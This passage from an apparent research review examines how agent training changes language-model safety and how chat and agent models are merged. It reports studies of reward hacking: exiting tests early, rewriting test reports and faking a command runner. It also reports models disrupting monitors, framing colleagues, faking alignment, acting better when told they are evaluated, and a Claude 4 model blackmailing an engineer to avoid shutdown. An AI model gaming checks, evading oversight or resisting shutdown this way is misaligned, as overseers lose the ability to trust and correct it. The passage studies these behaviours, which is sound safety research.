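| GLM-4 9B, web | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% | 70% → 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% | 83% → 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% | 41% → 31% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% | 23% → 26% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% | 36% → 11% |
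| GPT-4o mini, code | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% | 30% → 21% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% | 30% → 19% |

After training, the share of harmful web tasks that Llama refused fell by 24 percentage points, and the share it completed rose by 38 points. These changes are consistent with a test of 63 tasks, of which Llama would have refused 20 before training and 5 afterwards.

The other two models refused slightly more web tasks after training. Qwen's completion rate on the harmful tasks rose by 43 percentage points, but it had hardly refused any before training. It had mostly failed at them, and practice on web tasks made it more competent. Because completion depends on both willingness and skill, refusals are the better measure of willingness. On the coding tasks, refusals fell in all five models, by between 3 and 17 percentage points.

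Hahm and colleagues traced much of the change to the first few words of a response. Before the training, all of Llama's refusals on the web tasks had begun with "I cannot". After training on examples that start with an action, the model gave high probability to words that begin an action. When the researchers forced its responses to open with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task again, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22.4% to 10.3%.

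The model could evidently still refuse, but it no longer began its responses that way. This fits Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's idea that fine-tuning changes which task a model infers from a prompt more than it erases old abilities. If so, the model might still refuse a harmful question in an ordinary chat, because the question looks nothing like a web task. Hahm and colleagues didn't test such questions, so their results apply only to agents. Researchers who trained models to search the web have reported a split of this kind. Their models refused as often as the original model in ordinary use but were less safe when using the search tool.

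### Safety training that lasted

Plaut (2026) reached what looks like the opposite result in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model plays the agent, a second simulates its tools, and a third gives the attempt separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user says that a patient "needs a larger dosage of Metformin now" without giving the dose. A safe agent checks the records or asks the user instead of guessing.

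All 19 open-weight models Plaut tested did poorly on safety. One evaluator scored them between 1.2 and 1.8, and they usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut had expected the models to start out safe and become unsafe through helpfulness training. Developers had trained at least the main models for safety, but that safety training apparently hadn't taught them to be careful with tools.

He therefore trained four of the models for safety himself, using DPO on pairs of attempts at the same task, and then trained them for helpfulness in the same way. To measure how much of the safety gain survived, he computed

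persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Suppose a model scores 1.4 after helpfulness training only, 2.6 after safety training only, and 2.4 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. Then 1.0 of the 1.2-point difference remained, or 83%. Plaut found an average of 84%. When he trained for helpfulness first and safety second, only 4% to 11% of the difference in helpfulness remained.

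Plaut has no explanation of the mechanism and can't rule out that his helpfulness training was simply ineffective. His scoring rules suggest one reason it might have been. A pair of attempts entered the training data only if their scores differed by at least 2. An attempt in which the agent notices a missing detail and offers the user clear options typically scores 2 for helpfulness. Such an attempt can't be the rejected one in a pair, because no attempt can score 4, but it can be the preferred one when the other is an outright refusal that scores 0. Helpfulness training would therefore have done little to discourage the careful habit that safety training had taught. Haste was easier to train away, because an agent that rushed ahead scored 0 or 1 for safety and a careful one scored 3.

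The two studies used methods different enough that they could easily produce opposite results. Hahm and colleagues trained models to imitate examples in which the agent always acts, while Plaut trained on comparisons between a better attempt and a worse one. Plaut's method probably caused less drift, since Thede and colleagues found much less drift from DPO, which learns from comparisons, than from SFT, which learns by imitation, on the same data. Hahm and colleagues also measured whether an agent refuses a malicious request, whereas Plaut mostly measured whether it carries out an innocent one carefully.

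The two studies also started from different kinds of safety training. Llama's refusals came from its developer's general training, which may barely have covered the setting where Hahm and colleagues then changed its behaviour. Plaut trained first for safety and then for helpfulness on the same kind of task, with the same tools and format. His result would therefore be evidence that safety learned in agent work can survive more agent training, but not that safety learned in chat can.

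He also found that, across all his training runs, models that became safer became less helpful, and differences in one explained 77% of the variation in the other. Even training for both at once produced no model that was good at both, although some attempts in the training data were both safe and helpful. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 2.5 for safety and 2.6 for helpfulness. An agent can use its tools to find out what is safe and then do it, but the four small models learned mainly to hold back.

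### Cheating that spreads

Agent training can also teach misconduct that no user asked for, because the program that checks results can mark failed work as successful. For example, a coding agent might earn a reward when its program passes the tests. If the agent makes the program exit early with the status code for success, the tests never run and the agent still gets the reward. Researchers call this reward hacking.

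In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) told a model about possible cheats, either in its prompts or by training it on invented documents that described them. They then trained it with RL in real coding environments from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing a coding task. It cooperated with malicious users, attempted sabotage, and pretended to share its developer's aims.

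The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. It behaved well again on chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks. At least in this set-up, what a model learns from cheating at code can affect how it behaves in conversation. The difference between its chat and agent behaviour appeared only after the safety training, so training confined to chat can itself create this difference by correcting only the chat behaviour.

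More varied safety training, preventing the cheating, and inoculation prompting also improved behavior on the agent tasks. Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable there.

### A partial replication

The original experiment used Anthropic's own models and training environments, which outsiders can't inspect. Golechha, Black and Bloom report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that researchers at the UK AI Security Institute therefore repeated it with open ones. They trained four models on competitive programming problems with three built-in cheats: exiting early, making every comparison with the right answer come out true, and rewriting the test report.

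In one version, the system prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. In the other, the model learned about them from about 70,000 invented documents. All four models learned to cheat in the prompted version under most settings. With only the documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

Wider misconduct was much less consistent. The table gives the share of responses that a strict model judge marked as misconduct in runs where the model had learned to cheat. For the prompted version it shows three of the worst runs. Two of the tests ask the model questions, and the other two give it a chance to disrupt a system that monitors it or to frame a colleague:

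| Model and source of the cheats | General questions | Questions about its alignment | Disrupted monitor | Framed colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, first run | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, second run | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
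| Olmo 32B, documents, first run | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, second run | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

A tester who only asked questions would have found little wrong with any of these models. The first run of Olmo 7B gave bad answers to 2.5% of general questions but framed a colleague in 65% of attempts. Chat safety training can't explain the gap, because none followed the RL in these runs. Misconduct learned in coding may carry over more readily to situations where the model can act than to answering questions. Or the two scenarios may draw out misconduct more easily than the questions do, which would produce a gap in almost any model.

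Cheating doesn't explain all of the misconduct either. Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B already misbehaved more after being given the documents, before any RL. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no such effect in their model. A copy of Olmo 7B that went through the same RL with the cheats disabled also misbehaved slightly more, so the rise in the smaller model is less certain than the 65% figure suggests.

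In the replication, models trained with a higher KL penalty still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt at the problem. Golechha and colleagues also saw less misconduct beyond the cheating itself in those runs and think the two may be connected, though they had only a few comparisons. Still, the penalty could make cheating harder to notice without preventing it.

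### Cheating that stayed put

Yudelson and Ivanov saw even less spread in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 in a wide range of coding environments that needed different cheats, and the models found these without being told that any existed. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before cheating, and on some tasks it replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success.

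Both models cheated more than before in environments they had never seen, including a chess test where they could tamper with the game. They did this mostly in coding tasks or where the scoring method was fairly obvious. Often they tried one trick and gave up when it failed.

Almost nothing else changed. Rates of misconduct on questions about values and character stayed around 1%, and scores on the tests from MacDiarmid and colleagues were near zero. The exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted its monitor both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to provoke wider misconduct by adding prompts partway through training that called cheating "profoundly unsafe and completely unacceptable". The models briefly cheated less and then resumed, and their other behavior did not visibly change.

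| Study | Models | How they learned of the cheats | Training environments | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's | Documents or prompts | Anthropic's real coding tasks | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Documents or prompts | Programming contests with three cheats | Inconsistent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | GPT-OSS, Kimi K2.5 | By themselves, during RL | Varied coding tasks with many cheats | Almost none |

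The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Yudelson and Ivanov made both of their models misbehave widely by fine-tuning them on insecure code. A more plausible explanation is that the models differed in what they had already learned about cheating. A model trained on thousands of documents about reward hacking may treat it as one recognisable kind of bad behaviour, so practising it may also bring out other behaviour that the model associates with being bad. Without that background, a model that finds tricks one at a time may learn only those tricks.

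This explanation is incomplete, because MacDiarmid and colleagues also found misconduct when they used prompts and no documents. The prompts may have had the same effect as the documents. But Yudelson and Ivanov also sternly warned their model that cheating was wrong, and the warnings changed nothing. They gave those warnings after the model had learned to cheat, so the comparison isn't exact.

The variety of the cheats could also have mattered. Apollo Research's framework predicts that varied training favours broad strategies, such as a general drive to seek reward. Yudelson and Ivanov built their environments partly to encourage such a drive, but they think the models instead acquired a toolkit with "some light drive" to use it. Their RL may have been too short or too poorly tuned to produce a stronger one, and a slight length penalty may have discouraged the models from exploring. Kimi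 in particular was hard to train.

Published results may also exaggerate how easily cheating spreads. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's post wrote that several private attempts to produce wider misconduct through RL had failed and were never published. That is hearsay, but it would be unsurprising, since a model that learns to cheat but shows no wider misconduct is a less interesting result to publish.

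### A selfish strategy in a simple game

Training that doesn't involve cheating can still change how a model answers questions. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to play repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In each round, both players choose to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent that always cooperates, defecting earns 2 more points per round, so RL for the highest payoff teaches the model to defect.

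Jiao and colleagues then gave the model different tests of social preferences, including the Dictator Game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give away, and a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish than the original. The training game rewarded one trait and the tests measured much the same trait, so the behavior generalized only a fairly short way. The training also didn't involve tools or long tasks. The result does show that a reward with no human judge can change how a model answers questions about its preferences. If an agent spends weeks in environments that reward exploiting others, its developer has reason to check for the same change.

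### Personas that fade outside chat

The effects of chat training can also fail to carry over to agent work. Maiya and colleagues used chat data to train three small open models to take on personas, such as sarcastic, poetic or remorseful, and trained a classifier to recognise the persona from a reply. A follow-up experiment tested ten of these personas in ordinary chat and as agents. The agent had a long system prompt, a list of tools and a task, and it worked until it sent an email, which the classifier then labelled by persona.

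In chat, the classifier scored 0.94 for the Llama models, 0.91 for Gemma and 0.86 for Qwen. (The score is macro-F1, an average across the personas that accounts for both misses and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.) On the agents' emails it scored between 0.29 and 0.55. Random guessing would score about 0.09, so the personas were still detectable in the emails, but less so than in chat.

The classifier learned from chat replies, so it might be bad at classifying emails. To check this, the experimenter removed the agent instructions and asked the same models to draft the email in chat. Most of the gap came from the agent set-up, which made a sarcastic assistant noticeably less sarcastic, and a smaller part came from the email format. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and light training, and larger models with more thorough character training may keep their character better.

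Users might well prefer an agent that drops the sarcasm in business emails. It is more worrying when honesty or restraint that the developer taught in chat fades in agent work.

### Claude 4 and safety training without tools

Anthropic ran into that problem with its Claude 4 models in 2025. In fictional test scenarios, the models sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report that nearly all of the training against harmful behaviour at that time consisted of chats without tools. That training had been enough for models that mainly chatted, but not for agents.

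They considered three explanations for the blackmail. The safety training might have rewarded it by mistake, other training might have taught it, or the safety training might have had a gap, leaving the model to fall back on what it had learned from text, including science fiction about AI. They think the gap was largely responsible. In support of this, models misbehaved more in one scenario when the AI was not named Claude, as if some of the safety training applied only under that name.

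They also point out that misconduct decreased during RL, which it shouldn't have if RL was the cause. But the RL in that experiment used environments that target harmlessness, so the decrease is little evidence of whether RL on coding and other agent tasks makes misconduct more likely. The missing safety training could explain why nothing stopped the model, whatever role agent training played.

### Reasons carried over better than actions

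Kutasov and colleagues then tried several kinds of extra training on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three such scenarios:

| Extra training | Amount (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the AI acts well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which it also explains its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
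| Chats advising a user with an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the chats in the last row, the user faces the dilemma, and the model has no tools and only gives advice. Surprisingly, training on these chats worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. So what a model learns in chat can affect how it behaves as an agent.

The result depended on the quality of the advice. To produce each example, one Claude model wrote an answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, barely lower than with no extra training. Lessons taught in a chat format can carry over, but they don't always.

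Another weakness of training on scenarios that resembled the test was that it lowered misconduct on that test but not on separate automated audits of the model's behaviour. A developer who trains this way can no longer learn much from the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose developers used this kind of data, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have such training.

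Kutasov and colleagues also added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the chats used for safety training with RL. The tools were useless for the request, and the user's message stayed the same. With these additions, the model improved somewhat faster on the agent scenarios. Paturi and colleagues had found that a useless tool can make a model fail at easy questions. In this training, useless tools helped, presumably because the model learned that the rules it follows in chat still apply when tools are listed.

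### Documents about good behaviour

Developers can also try to shape character before chat training begins, when the model is still learning from documents. Kutasov and colleagues wrote documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of them about blackmail. Training on these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one set of experiments. The improvement lasted through later RL.

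Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used documents of this kind to influence what a model learns from later training. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which description of proper behaviour they had been trained on first. The method also substantially reduced misconduct in agent tests. If the same chat examples can lead to different values in different models, a developer can't tell from the examples alone how a model will behave when it has tools.

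OpenAI had less success with this approach. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs, which made it behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. This effect tended to disappear after the model had learned to reason. On more realistic tests of chat and agent work, the documents had no noticeable effect, and documents about well-behaved AIs gave much the same scores.

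The results don't directly contradict each other, because the documents, the models and the later training all differed. Anthropic's improvements survived RL aimed at harmlessness, which pushes in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's faded during training for reasoning, and there is no particular reason to expect that kind of training to preserve them. OpenAI's result seems more relevant to a model that goes on to weeks of agent training, but the most useful experiment would be to train a model on Anthropic's documents, put it through a long agent run, and test whether the improvements last.

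Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team (which studies what happens inside models), said in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, according to his *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The advice experiment had succeeded seven months earlier but evidently hadn't solved the problem.

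### What a clean chat test can hide

Language models already have some habits in chat that they don't show in agent work, and vice versa. But other behaviour carries over. The personas were still recognisable in emails, advice given in chat nearly eliminated blackmail by agents, and cheating at code spread to conversation in Anthropic's experiment. How much carries over seems to depend on what the training teaches. Teaching a general reason for acting well carried over more than giving examples of the right action, while teaching a collection of coding tricks had hardly any effect outside coding.

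Little evidence so far suggests that agent training makes models comply with more harmful requests in ordinary chat. But few researchers have checked, and several of the studies that found damage tested models only as agents. When researchers tested both settings, models usually behaved worse as agents than in chat.

A good score on chat tests is therefore poor evidence about how a model behaves as an agent. If a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 chat prompts, the true rate for prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but the result puts no limit on how often the model would misbehave when using a browser to meet a deadline. Adding a few agent tasks to the same test doesn't help much if the developer looks only at the overall rate. Suppose a test is 90% chat and 10% agent tasks, and a model misbehaves in 10% of the chats and 40% of the agent tasks. The overall rate is 13%. If safety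 training then removes all the misconduct in chat and none in agent work, the overall rate falls by more than two-thirds, to 4%, even though the model still misbehaves in 40% of agent tasks.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Golechha and colleagues found that telling one of their cheating models that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to behave ethically. Their samples were small, and they aren't confident in the effect. Short, artificial chat prompts may be the most likely to produce good behaviour that doesn't last, if the effect is real.

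Running chat prompts with and without tools listed would reveal some of this, but a test of refusals also needs a version that tells the model to act. For example, the test could ask how to spread a false story, ask the same question with tools listed, and then instruct the model to post the story on a website. If refusals weaken after agent training only for the instruction, chat users are fairly safe.

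## Training chat and agent behaviour separately and merging them

### Mixing chat into agent training

The simplest way to protect chat behaviour is to keep some chat in the training, either as example conversations in the SFT data or as chat prompts with their own reward in the RL run. The chat loss then counteracts changes in how the model converses. Since methods such as gradient surgery seem to add little, the main decision is how much chat to include.

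That amount is easy to misjudge because agent attempts are much longer than chat replies. Suppose half the attempts in a batch are chat replies of 500 tokens and half are agent attempts of 20,000 tokens. If the loss is an average over all tokens, chat supplies 500 of every 20,500 tokens, or about 2.4%. Averaging within each attempt first would give chat half the weight, but each agent token would then count one-fortieth as much as a chat token.

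Training skills together can also leave each one weaker than training them separately. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B with RL on mathematics, instruction following and software engineering together, and a specialist in each subject from the same starting model. With a similar number of attempts per subject, the mixed model gained 84% to 91% as much as the specialist in each subject. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found a related effect within a single task. Given identical search results, a model that had learned to search and reason in the same weights answered fewer questions correctly than one with a separate adapter for each skill.

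Mixing chat and agent training in one run also makes each schedule depend on the other. A failure like the collapse of Reflection AI's first chat recipe could spoil weeks of agent training or force a restart, whereas only the chat run would have to start again if the models were trained separately.

### The see-saw effect

Developers often report that a model gains in one domain as it loses in another, which they call the see-saw effect. The KwaiKAT team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou describes it in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026). The team had to combine five specialist models, for software engineering, general agent work, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. It attributes the effect both to averaging the models' weights, which can disrupt what each one has learned, and to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on recorded examples, which trains a model on text unlike what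 it writes itself.

Training on one domain after another can also weaken earlier skills as later ones improve. When Ma, Wei and colleagues ran RL on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, the final model kept 98% of the instruction-following specialist's gain but only 57% of the mathematics specialist's. Its mathematics scores fell during the software stage. One would expect this if the two domains' gradients conflict and the software stage has no mathematics loss to counteract the drift.

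How training on one skill affects another depends on the order of training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a model on mathematics before science helped it learn science, but training it on mathematics afterwards lowered its science scores. Its puzzle skills hardly changed whatever else it learned. A developer therefore can't assume that agent training will harm chat just because chat training harms agent skills, or that the order that protects one skill will protect another.

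### Beam's two teachers

Reflection AI trained two models and merged them with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), instead of using a joint run or a sequence of stages. In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities for the next token. "On-policy" means the student learns on text it has written itself, and "multi-teacher" means different tasks can have different teachers.

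Beam had an agentic teacher, the product of its huge RL run, and an alignment teacher for conversation, safety and following instructions. Both started from the same checkpoint. The alignment teacher learned from these examples before its own RL:

| Type of example | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the agentic teacher, including software, science and terminal use | 58.0% | 56.2% |
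| Working with a user and tools | 17.3% | 10.0% |
| Conversations over one or more turns | 15.1% | 24.5% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| Instructions to follow over several turns | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| Safety | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Admitting ignorance | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| The model's identity | 0.5% | 0.01% |

Reflection AI found that the shared examples sped up the later merging. Using those examples also meant that the alignment teacher was never a pure chat model. If they taught an unwanted habit, both teachers could have it, and merging them would not remove it. The two graders that penalised needless questions affected only the alignment teacher's chat reward.

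The common starting point matters because a student learns best from a teacher whose outputs resemble its own. Ma, Wei and colleagues tested this by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model with different training. The initial KL divergence between student and teacher rose from about 0.04 to 0.19 per token. The student scored 51.6% on the AIME 2026 competition, compared with 65.3% when trained with the weaker specialist. In a variant that compared the two models on the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each step, training broke down and the score fell to 0.4%.

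### How the student learns from a teacher

The student, which became Beam, began with SFT on both teachers' example data, plus attempts by the two finished teachers. SFT alone did not bring it up to the level of both, so Reflection AI continued with MOPD. At each step the student attempted 512 tasks eight times each, giving 4,096 rollouts. A teacher then read each rollout and gave its own probabilities for every next token. There was no other reward. The student's loss was

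loss = (1 / N) × sum over all positions of KL(student ‖ teacher)

KL(student ‖ teacher) = sum over all tokens v of p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

N is the number of tokens the student wrote in the batch. At each position, p(v) is the student's probability that the next token is v, and q(v) is the teacher's, both given the prompt and the rollout so far. The second sum covers the whole vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

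Take the request for a long weekend in Lisbon. Suppose the student would open with a question 40% of the time, with advice 50% of the time and with a table 10% of the time, while the alignment teacher's figures are 10%, 85% and 5%. Treating each opening as a single token, the divergence is

0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.85) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.05) ≈ 0.55 − 0.27 + 0.07 ≈ 0.36

The question contributes most, so the student lowers its loss mainly by asking less and giving advice more often.

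This loss is called the reverse KL because it weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. It heavily penalises the student for producing text that the teacher almost never would, but hardly penalises it for leaving out text that the teacher produces occasionally. If the teacher opens 5% of its replies with a joke and the student never does, but otherwise matches it, the divergence is only about 0.05. A merged model could therefore have less varied output than its teachers.

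MOPD also controls style more directly than RL with a verifiable reward. When RL rewards code for passing tests, a heading in the final message doesn't affect the reward, but MOPD trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the heading as well as the code. The student will copy the teacher's style along with its skill, so the choice of teacher for each task matters.

Beam's loss averages over every token in the batch, so long agent rollouts count for much more than short chats. Ma, Wei and colleagues instead divide each rollout's loss by its length. Reflection AI's formula doesn't correct for length, although a developer can partly compensate by including more chat tasks.

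### How Beam's tasks are assigned to teachers

Reflection AI set the chance of each teacher by task family:

| Task family | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding, terminal use and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use that needs only reasoning | 100% | 0% |
| Other tool use | 60% | 40% |
| Following instructions | 50% | 50% |
| Long documents and questions about supplied text | 50% | 50% |
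| Conversation, safety, identity and admitting ignorance | 0% | 100% |

For shared families, the system draws a teacher separately for each rollout. Suppose the chance of the agentic teacher were 75%, a value that Beam doesn't use. Of eight rollouts on one task, it would score six on average and the alignment teacher two. The split would be exactly six to two only 31% of the time, and in 10% of cases the agentic teacher would score all eight. Over thousands of rollouts these differences even out, and the student in effect minimises

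0.75 × KL(student ‖ agentic teacher) + 0.25 × KL(student ‖ alignment teacher)

For a choice between two tokens, setting the derivative to zero gives

student's log-odds = 0.75 × agentic teacher's log-odds + 0.25 × alignment teacher's log-odds

Suppose the agentic teacher asks a question at a certain point 1% of the time and the alignment teacher does so 30% of the time. The best student asks 2.5% of the time, below the 8% that a simple weighted average gives. With a 50–50 split, it asks about 6% of the time, while the average is 15.5%. If either teacher almost never shows a habit, that habit will therefore mostly disappear from tasks they share. This helps if the habit is a mannerism of one teacher, but it could also remove useful questions.

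### How well the merged model recovers its teachers

Reflection AI compared the merged student with whichever teachers had supervised each kind of task. These are nine of the 15 results:

| Benchmark | Agentic teacher | Alignment teacher | Merged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software) | 43.4 | – | 40.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 62.2 | – | 67.1 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | 77.7 | – | 80.1 |
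| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 97.3 | – | 96.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.2 | – | 90.0 |
| τ³ Banking (customer service) | – | 26.0 | 35.1 |
| IFBench (instructions) | – | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 66.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| AA-Omniscience (knowledge and restraint) | 0.2 | 10.7 | 11.3 |

The student matched or beat the better teacher on 11 of the 15 tests. It trailed by 3.2 points on DeepSWE and by less than one point on each of the other three. The gain in customer service may come from combining the agentic teacher's skill with tools and the alignment teacher's training with users.

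The scores show that merging preserved ability well, but they don't measure whether the student asks questions, uses headings or searches as often as the alignment teacher does. Reflection AI could easily test this by giving the same everyday requests to both teachers and the student.

### Merging the weights directly

A developer can also combine specialists without further training, provided that they share a starting point:

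merged weights = starting weights + sum over specialists of c × (specialist's weights − starting weights)

With three specialists, plain averaging sets each c to 1/3. Task arithmetic allows other values, often larger ones. Ma, Wei and colleagues compared both with MOPD and with other ways of combining the same three subjects. A score of 0% means no gain over the starting model, and 100% means matching the specialists:

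| Method | Average share of the specialists' gains |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% |
| Mixed RL | 88% |
| Task arithmetic | 86% |
| SFT on the specialists' attempts | 82% |
| RL on one subject after another | 78% |
| Plain averaging | 33% |

Plain averaging keeps a third of each specialist's change in weights, and here it also kept about a third of the gains. MOPD's lead over mixed RL is less certain. On the software test, it is 1.6 percentage points, or eight of 500 tasks. MOPD reached its best level in instruction following and software with 25,000 to 30,000 attempts per subject, while mixed RL needed 150,000 or more. However, MOPD's count leaves out the similar number of attempts used to train each specialist.

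In October 2026, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, argued that much of MOPD's reported advantage comes from badly tuned alternatives. They trained four small models in two settings. One combined mathematics, instruction following and database work, and the other combined three kinds of agent work. They tuned the learning rate separately for each distillation method and used only the teachers' successful attempts for SFT. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

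| Method | Gains recovered, mixed subjects | Gains recovered, agent work |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the teachers' attempts | 98.2% | 99.0% |
| MOPD | 97.9% | 99.3% |
| Mixed RL | 102.3% | 100.3% |
| Best weight merge | 98.9% | 99.0% |

MOPD took 383 GPU-hours in the mixed setting and 416 in the agent setting, compared with 26 and 18 for SFT. These figures exclude the one-time generation of the teachers' attempts. Merging the weights took minutes on ordinary processors, plus some GPU time to choose the coefficients. Merging worked less well for the smallest model, which recovered 87% of the gains on average, and for specialists whose skills overlapped.

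Methods with equal accuracy still behaved differently. On the tasks the teachers had been trained on, the distillation methods made answers 23% to 29% shorter in the mixed setting and 22% to 67% longer in the agent setting, with the largest changes from MOPD. A developer who chooses a method by its test scores could therefore change answer length without noticing.

The October study is better evidence than the earlier one on whether MOPD is worth the resources it takes, because it tuned each method. However, its models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the specialists hadn't been through weeks of agent training. Neither study trained a specialist in open-ended conversation. Xiaomi also used MOPD on MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat its teachers on most tests, but Xiaomi didn't compare MOPD with tuned SFT.

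### When merging loses ground

MOPD can fail when the student rarely produces anything like the behaviour it is meant to learn from a teacher. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) combined five specialists, three trained with SFT and two with RL. With plain MOPD, a 4-billion-parameter student recovered only 42.8% of the specialists' gains on average. It completed 7.9% of tool-use tasks, compared with 66.7% for the tool-use specialist.

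The teacher gives feedback only on text the student has produced, so it can't easily teach long tool-using attempts that the student never begins. A round of SFT before MOPD raised average recovery to 59.0%, and starting from an equal merge of the specialists raised it to 53.8%. Kim and colleagues then paused MOPD every 25 steps to add more of the weight changes from any specialist whose skill was lagging, which raised recovery to 86.9% and tool use to 69.3%. Beam's SFT on both teachers' data presumably helped it avoid this problem.

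Combining the two methods can also cost something. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Policy Discrepancy*, merged the weights of three specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, and then continued with their own version of MOPD. It gave more weight to subjects in which the student still lagged behind the teacher:

| Method | Average of six tests | Code, first test | Code, second test |
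|---|---|---|---|
| Weight merge only | 31.48 | 23.83 | 22.69 |
| Plain MOPD | 31.36 | 21.92 | 22.34 |
| Weight merge, then adjusted MOPD | 32.22 | 22.75 | 21.60 |

The combination had the best average but scored about a point lower on each code test than the weight merge alone, even though code received the largest share of the training weight in this run. The see-saw effect can therefore persist even when each domain has its own teacher, though differences of about a point on small models could partly be noise.

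Yang and colleagues also found that the student often matched a teacher's ability while its token probabilities still differed from the teacher's. In mathematics, this was true at 170 of 200 training steps. Further imitation at that point may be pointless for skills with a right answer. It may still be useful for conversation, because the developer also wants to transfer the manner of a reply, and a student can give correct advice in the wrong tone.

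### Adding skills in stages

Companies often want to add a skill to a model they have already released. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Qiu (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student model on five specialist models one after another. Across 14 tests, this student scored 6.2 points lower than one that learned from all five at once.

Replaying some prompts from earlier domains recovered 5.8 of those points. In each stage, the model from the end of the previous stage was the teacher for the replayed prompts, so Qiu didn't need to keep the old specialists. A final recovery stage, in which saved models from every stage jointly taught the student, regained 5.9 points. GLM-5's post-training also ended with such a stage.

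A developer could therefore use the model from before agent training as the chat teacher. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) reports that NVIDIA used an earlier version of Nemotron 3 Ultra as the teacher for areas that no specialist covered.

Both repairs, replay and the recovery stage, usually lowered the score in the newest domain. Replay also takes more training steps with each added domain. At seven steps per earlier domain in every stage, five stages need 70 replay steps in all, and ten would need 315.

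Qiu also tried TIES, a weight-merging method designed to resolve conflicts between the specialists' changes. Merging all five specialists at once gave an average score more than 3 points above that of every trained version. All five had stayed extremely close to the starting model, which makes merging more likely to work. But when Qiu applied TIES one stage at a time, the model lost most of its refusals and responded safely to only 19.6% of harmful prompts, even though its average score was still above those of the trained versions.

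### Restoring a style with brief retraining

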